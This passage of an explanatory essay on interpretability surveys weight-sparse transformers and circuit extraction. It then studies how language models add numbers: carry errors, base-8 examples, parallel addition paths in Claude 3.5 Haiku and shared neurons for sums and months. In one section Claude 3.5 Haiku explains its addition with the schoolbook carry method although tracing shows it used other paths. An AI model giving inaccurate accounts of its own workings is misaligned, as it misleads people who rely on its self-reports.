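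A piece can be specialised and still depend on context. In another experiment, the method extracted 1,638 pieces that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, so some information about the surrounding text must reach it. An investigator would therefore still have to test it for leakage.

Like a weight mask, the method could also miss duplicates. It might leave a second adder in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey say this question is far from settled.

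### Training with most weights at zero

The other approach tries to prevent the mixing during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations. Weights of zero also can't carry interference, as *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* emphasises.

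The OpenAI team used learned masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. In one task, the model must close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons or other single numbers that the model computes) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end.

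The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. An investigator could check the other 32 one by one to see whether any of them lets in outside information. In an ordinary network, a single neuron can have thousands of incoming connections.

Inspecting another circuit showed that a model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The OpenAI team predicted from this that unmatched brackets in a comment would make the model miscount and that a very long list would dilute the signal. Both kinds of input caused errors, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same kind of error. Although the bracket counter is a specialised component, text unrelated to the list can still affect it.

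Small circuits can still be misleading. The replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* also found smaller circuits in sparse models for most tasks. But the same method found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. In another test, the model usually chose the right pronoun even when both people in the sentence had the same gender. Many of the circuits extracted from it almost never did, because the method had used only sentences with one man and one woman. The masks had found circuits that could do the task, but not always in the way the model did it. This is a weakness of the extraction method, and the sparse models themselves may still be easier to understand.

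In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than circuits. They removed each weight, had an AI model write a short rule for when the removal mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for about 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 10 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models.

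Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The OpenAI team couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this is still difficult. The largest model in which Han and colleagues measured overlap has roughly 1,000 times as many nonzero weights as any model that either approach has handled.

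To study ordinary models, the OpenAI team also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

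## A full case: arithmetic in language models

Addition is a good task for trying the whole procedure because thousands of sums with known answers are easy to generate, and changing one digit changes the answer in a known way. Li and Subramani also found that removing the parts exclusive to addition hurt performance on addition far more than on other tasks. The candidate component is the part of a language model that adds two numbers in a single step, when the model must answer without writing out any working. Its own input is the two numbers, its result is their sum, and everything else in the prompt is context.

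Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 9 billion weights and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Inputs that would test an adder

| Change to the input | Example | Result that would favour a closed adder |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 36 + 59 becomes 36 + 58 | The internal result falls by exactly 1, whatever the surrounding text. |
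| One carry | 36 + 53 becomes 36 + 54, so the last digits now total 10 | Mistakes depend on the digits alone, so the same sums go wrong in every context. |
| The format | "36 + 59", "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", or a story about 36 apples and 59 more | The same internal result appears in every format, even if the final answers differ. |
| The rule | Examples or instructions that call for wrong answers or for another base | The ordinary sum still appears inside the network, and a later step changes it. |

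Final answers alone are a poor guide to the last two rows, because the steps before and after the adder can also fail. A model might misread the story, or compute 95 but give a different answer. An investigator therefore also has to look for the sum inside the network.

### Errors near a carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to the open model Qwen3-4B. The model writes its answer one digit at a time, so this isn't quite single-step addition. But it starts with the leftmost digit, so for each digit it has to compute the carry from the columns to its right in one step.

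The team measures how close a carry is to changing with a number it calls the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column totals 14 and the units column totals 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1. If the potential were 0.98 or 1.02, a small error in estimating it would change the carry.

Most of the model's wrong digits were one too high or one too low, and they clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues fit this pattern by assuming that the model estimates the potential with a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then drops the fraction. Under this assumption, the model would get the carry wrong about 16 percent of the time when the potential is 0.95, and almost never when it is 1.5. The fitted curve accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the error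 rate.

The team also trained simple classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the model's last layer. The model got 86.3 percent of digits right. Combining the classifier's column total with the true carry would have given 96.0 percent, while combining the classifier's carry with the true column total would have given 90.5 percent, so the carry is the weaker part of the computation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers can recover the correct sum even when the model answers wrongly, but warns that such a classifier may be doing some of the addition itself.

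The errors can be predicted from the numbers being added, as we would expect if the adder is closed. But an adder that is open to context could make the same errors as long as the context stayed the same. Testing for closure would require putting the same sums in very different texts and checking whether the model gets the same ones wrong.

### Examples that teach a different rule

A model given the examples "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" can learn to answer "3+3=" with 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found that all six models they tested could learn this rule. They then looked for the part of Gemma-2 9B that adds the extra 1.

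The main effect came from six attention heads that attend to the answers in the examples. With 16 examples, the model followed the new rule on 86 percent of single-digit problems. The team replaced the output of those six heads with their output on a prompt containing ordinary sums, and left the rest of the run unchanged. The model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

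A closed adder with a later correction would produce this result. The misleading examples came before the problem, so they could have influenced the addition, and they clearly influenced the answer. But once the six heads no longer carried that influence, the ordinary sum remained.

The extra 1 also didn't require an addition problem. Ye and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the expected answer is 3. Adding the output of the six heads and three weaker ones shifted the model's output towards 4.

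However, the experiment measured only the final answer. Single-digit sums are so easy that the examples could have disturbed the adder slightly without changing the answer. The experiment also tested only one kind of contrary information, a pattern of examples. A warning, or a false claim about one sum, might reach the adder by another route.

Arithmetic in base 8 is a harder test because the correction depends on the digits. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 32 examples of base-8 sums and then tested 100 problems of each of three kinds:

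- When there is no carry, as in 60 + 16 = 76, the decimal sum is already right. The model left it unchanged in 93 cases.
- When the last digits total 8 or 9, both digits of the decimal sum have to change. For example, 13 + 35 is 50 in base 8, not 48. The model made both changes in 16 cases and neither in 68.
- When the last digits total 10 or more, only the last digit has to change. For example, 25 + 16 is 43 in base 8, not 41. The model got 14 of these right and gave the decimal sum in 83.

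The model gave the decimal sum for all 300 problems when the six heads' output was replaced. It seems to add in base 10 regardless of what the examples show, and then adjust the result, often incorrectly.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, trains a substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute has 30 million features. Each is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can recognise. The researchers traced which features influence one another on a given prompt, then checked the main links by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

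For 36 + 59, the features formed two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" led to a feature for "a sum near 92". The other path used only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to one for "a sum ending in 5". Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

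*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, so features for the last digit don't depend on the substitute.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts with no written sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where an observation began at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45. In a list of references, the feature was active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

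Context also determines how the model uses the result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 plus 5 pushed the model towards answering 9 and also supplied the 9 for the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, favoured the second use, and the model correctly answered 27. In the notation f(x, z) = g(h(x), z), context clearly affects g, but these experiments don't show whether it also affects h.

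Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where the method worked. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The model may have other paths for addition that they didn't see.

### How the model described its method

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two parallel paths.

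The mismatch is evidence of inaccessibility in Fodor's sense. The part of the model that produces explanations had access to the sum but apparently not to the steps that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process that nobody describes to it.

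Encapsulation concerns information going into the adder from the rest of the network, rather than out of it. A system may be unable to report how one of its processes works and still influence that process. For example, people often can't say why a wine tastes better to them, although its price may have influenced the taste. Similarly, a model's inaccurate explanation of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't show whether a false claim in the prompt could alter the sum.

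One conversation is weak evidence that the model can't access information about its own method. The model may have some of that information but give the textbook explanation because that is the usual answer. A better test would be to block one of the two paths and check whether the explanation changes. Researchers could also ask the model to choose between several descriptions of its method that are equally unusual in training text.

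### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights in their influential paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They concluded that language models have no general procedure for arithmetic and rely instead on a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a narrow rule carried out by individual neurons. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer.

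About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The team checked these neurons against a list of simple patterns, such as a range of results, a remainder after division or a particular digit, and matched 91 percent of the neurons to at least one pattern. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems to which it applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer.

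The problems the model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than those it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a lack of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the applicable neurons gave the correct answer less total support.

A bag of rules would also be an encapsulated component if each rule responded only to the two numbers, though it is sometimes contrasted with an adder. Similarly, a printed table of sums contains no general procedure, but a reader's beliefs can't change its entries. A bag of rules would be harder to find than an adder, because an investigator would have to identify thousands of neurons and test them together.

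Training may determine which kind of mechanism develops. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model, trained only on multiplication in a suitable format, that represents each carry explicitly. The paper contrasts this with large pretrained models, where earlier studies found no systematic right-to-left carrying.

### The same neurons for sums, months and hours

More recent work has found a compact mechanism inside the larger collection. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than counting round a circle of twelve months.

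The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. Each group of these neurons represents the sum as a position on a circle. On a circle with ten positions, 4, 14 and 24 are in the same place, so the position gives the last digit. A circle with two positions shows whether the sum is odd or even, and other circles have 5, 20, 50 or 100 positions. Several circles together narrow the answer down to one number, much as the two paths in Claude did for 95.

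| Task | Unchanged model | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

Feucht and colleagues also copied results between tasks, the test for a narrow channel described earlier. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February" whatever the question was. Such transfers worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. They also copied the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem. In more than 60 percent of transfers of this kind, the model gave the expected sum, here 14, or that sum plus 100.

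For calculations with months, these exchanges involved at most 24 of the 4,096 independent directions in the layer's activations, so the channel that carries the sum is narrow. But the team has not yet done the opposite check, which is to hold the sum fixed while changing everything else. When the team set the positions on the circles directly, it had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, and the effect varied from prompt to prompt. Other information about the answer may well reach the output by another route.

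Some failures clearly happen after the addition. When the model gave the wrong month, the correct sum was often still present, and copying it into an addition problem produced the right number 63 percent of the time. Given "twenty months after October", for example, the model could compute 30 but not convert it to June.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared how three Llama models solve arithmetic problems written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

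Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. The result is good evidence for a shared circuit but weaker evidence about why the model failed. By the later layers, the copied activations already contain the correct answer, so inserting them would probably fix the output even if the model had originally failed because it misread the word problem.

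For addition, only 53.9 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats. Some of these differences may only reflect the cut-off for counting a match. If they are real, the wording of a problem changes how some of these neurons respond to its numbers, even though the sum the neurons produce together may be the same.

It is unclear how many components there are. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the phrase "the addition circuit" because the 28 neurons carry out several parallel computations, each of which is ambiguous without the others. They could still count as one component if they share inputs and produce a single sum, but an investigator could equally call each circle a component.

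### Running one task on another's circuit

An adder could also borrow most of its parts from language processing. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this in five models with ten tasks:

- calculating expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, in symbols or in words
- solving word problems
- converting expressions from symbols to words, or from words to symbols, without calculating them
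- naming the part of an expression to calculate first
- finding the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence
- choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, a pronoun that fits a person, or the category to which a thing belongs

For each task, the team identified a circuit by using attribution patching to select the 2.5 percent of connections with the largest estimated effect. Overlap between circuits was low for most pairs of tasks, but relatively high between calculation in symbols and calculation in words, and between the two conversion tasks. The calculation and conversion tasks used the same expressions but had clearly different circuits, so the overlap reflects the task more than the input expressions.

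The team then ran each task on every other task's circuit. They kept the connections in one circuit as they were and gave all the others the values they would have on an altered input with a different answer. The measure is

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on the altered input) / (score on the original input − score on the altered input)

The score is usually the model's preference for the correct answer over the altered input's answer. If it is 6 on the original input, −4 on the altered one and 2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 6/10, or 0.6. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

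| Circuit kept | Calculation in symbols | Calculation in words | Symbols to words | Subject and verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in symbols | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Symbols to words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject and verb | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits are nearly interchangeable, but neither works for subject-verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language are largely separate in these models.

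The separation is less clear in the other direction. The circuit for subjects and verbs scored 0.24 on calculation, 40 percent of the score of calculation's own circuit. The circuit for converting symbols to words reached 80 percent of that score, although converting symbols involves no calculation. When the team instead chose the smallest circuit that could do each task well, the conversion circuits helped less with other tasks. Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much of the remaining effect is specific to language. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few influential connections may serve several tasks, so low overlap doesn't establish that two circuits are independent.

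Calculation and parsing also seem less closely related than one might expect. To work out 6 + 2 * 5, a person has to see that 2 * 5 comes first. The calculation circuit scored only 0.36 at naming that part, barely more than the 0.31 scored by the circuit for subjects and verbs. The team suggests that the models may handle several terms at once instead of following the order people learn.

### A verdict on each property

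| Property | Verdict | Direct test? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Yes. Errors cluster where a carry is close to changing. | Yes, for sums of long numbers |
| Persistent | The answer often isn't, because examples can change it. The ordinary sum behind it seems to be. | Partly. The tests used examples, not warnings or instructions. |
| Specialised | Largely. The important neurons serve addition in many forms, and calculation circuits do little for grammar. | Yes, but language circuits also recover part of the calculation |
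| Encapsulated | Undecided. The off-by-one and base-8 results favour it. | No |
| Inaccessible to self-report | Probably. The model described a method that it had not used. | No. The evidence is one conversation. |
| Free of shared parts | No. Sums, dates and times use the same neurons, and more than half of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation also serve another. | Yes |

A search limited to persistent answers would have missed the adder, because examples easily change the answer even though the component behind it may be encapsulated.

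The leakage test described earlier now looks feasible in Llama-3.1-8B, because Feucht and colleagues found where the sum appears and how to read it. On the circle with ten positions, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so the result of 17 + 25 should be at 72 degrees. Leakage from a false claim that the answer is 43 would shift the result towards 108 degrees.
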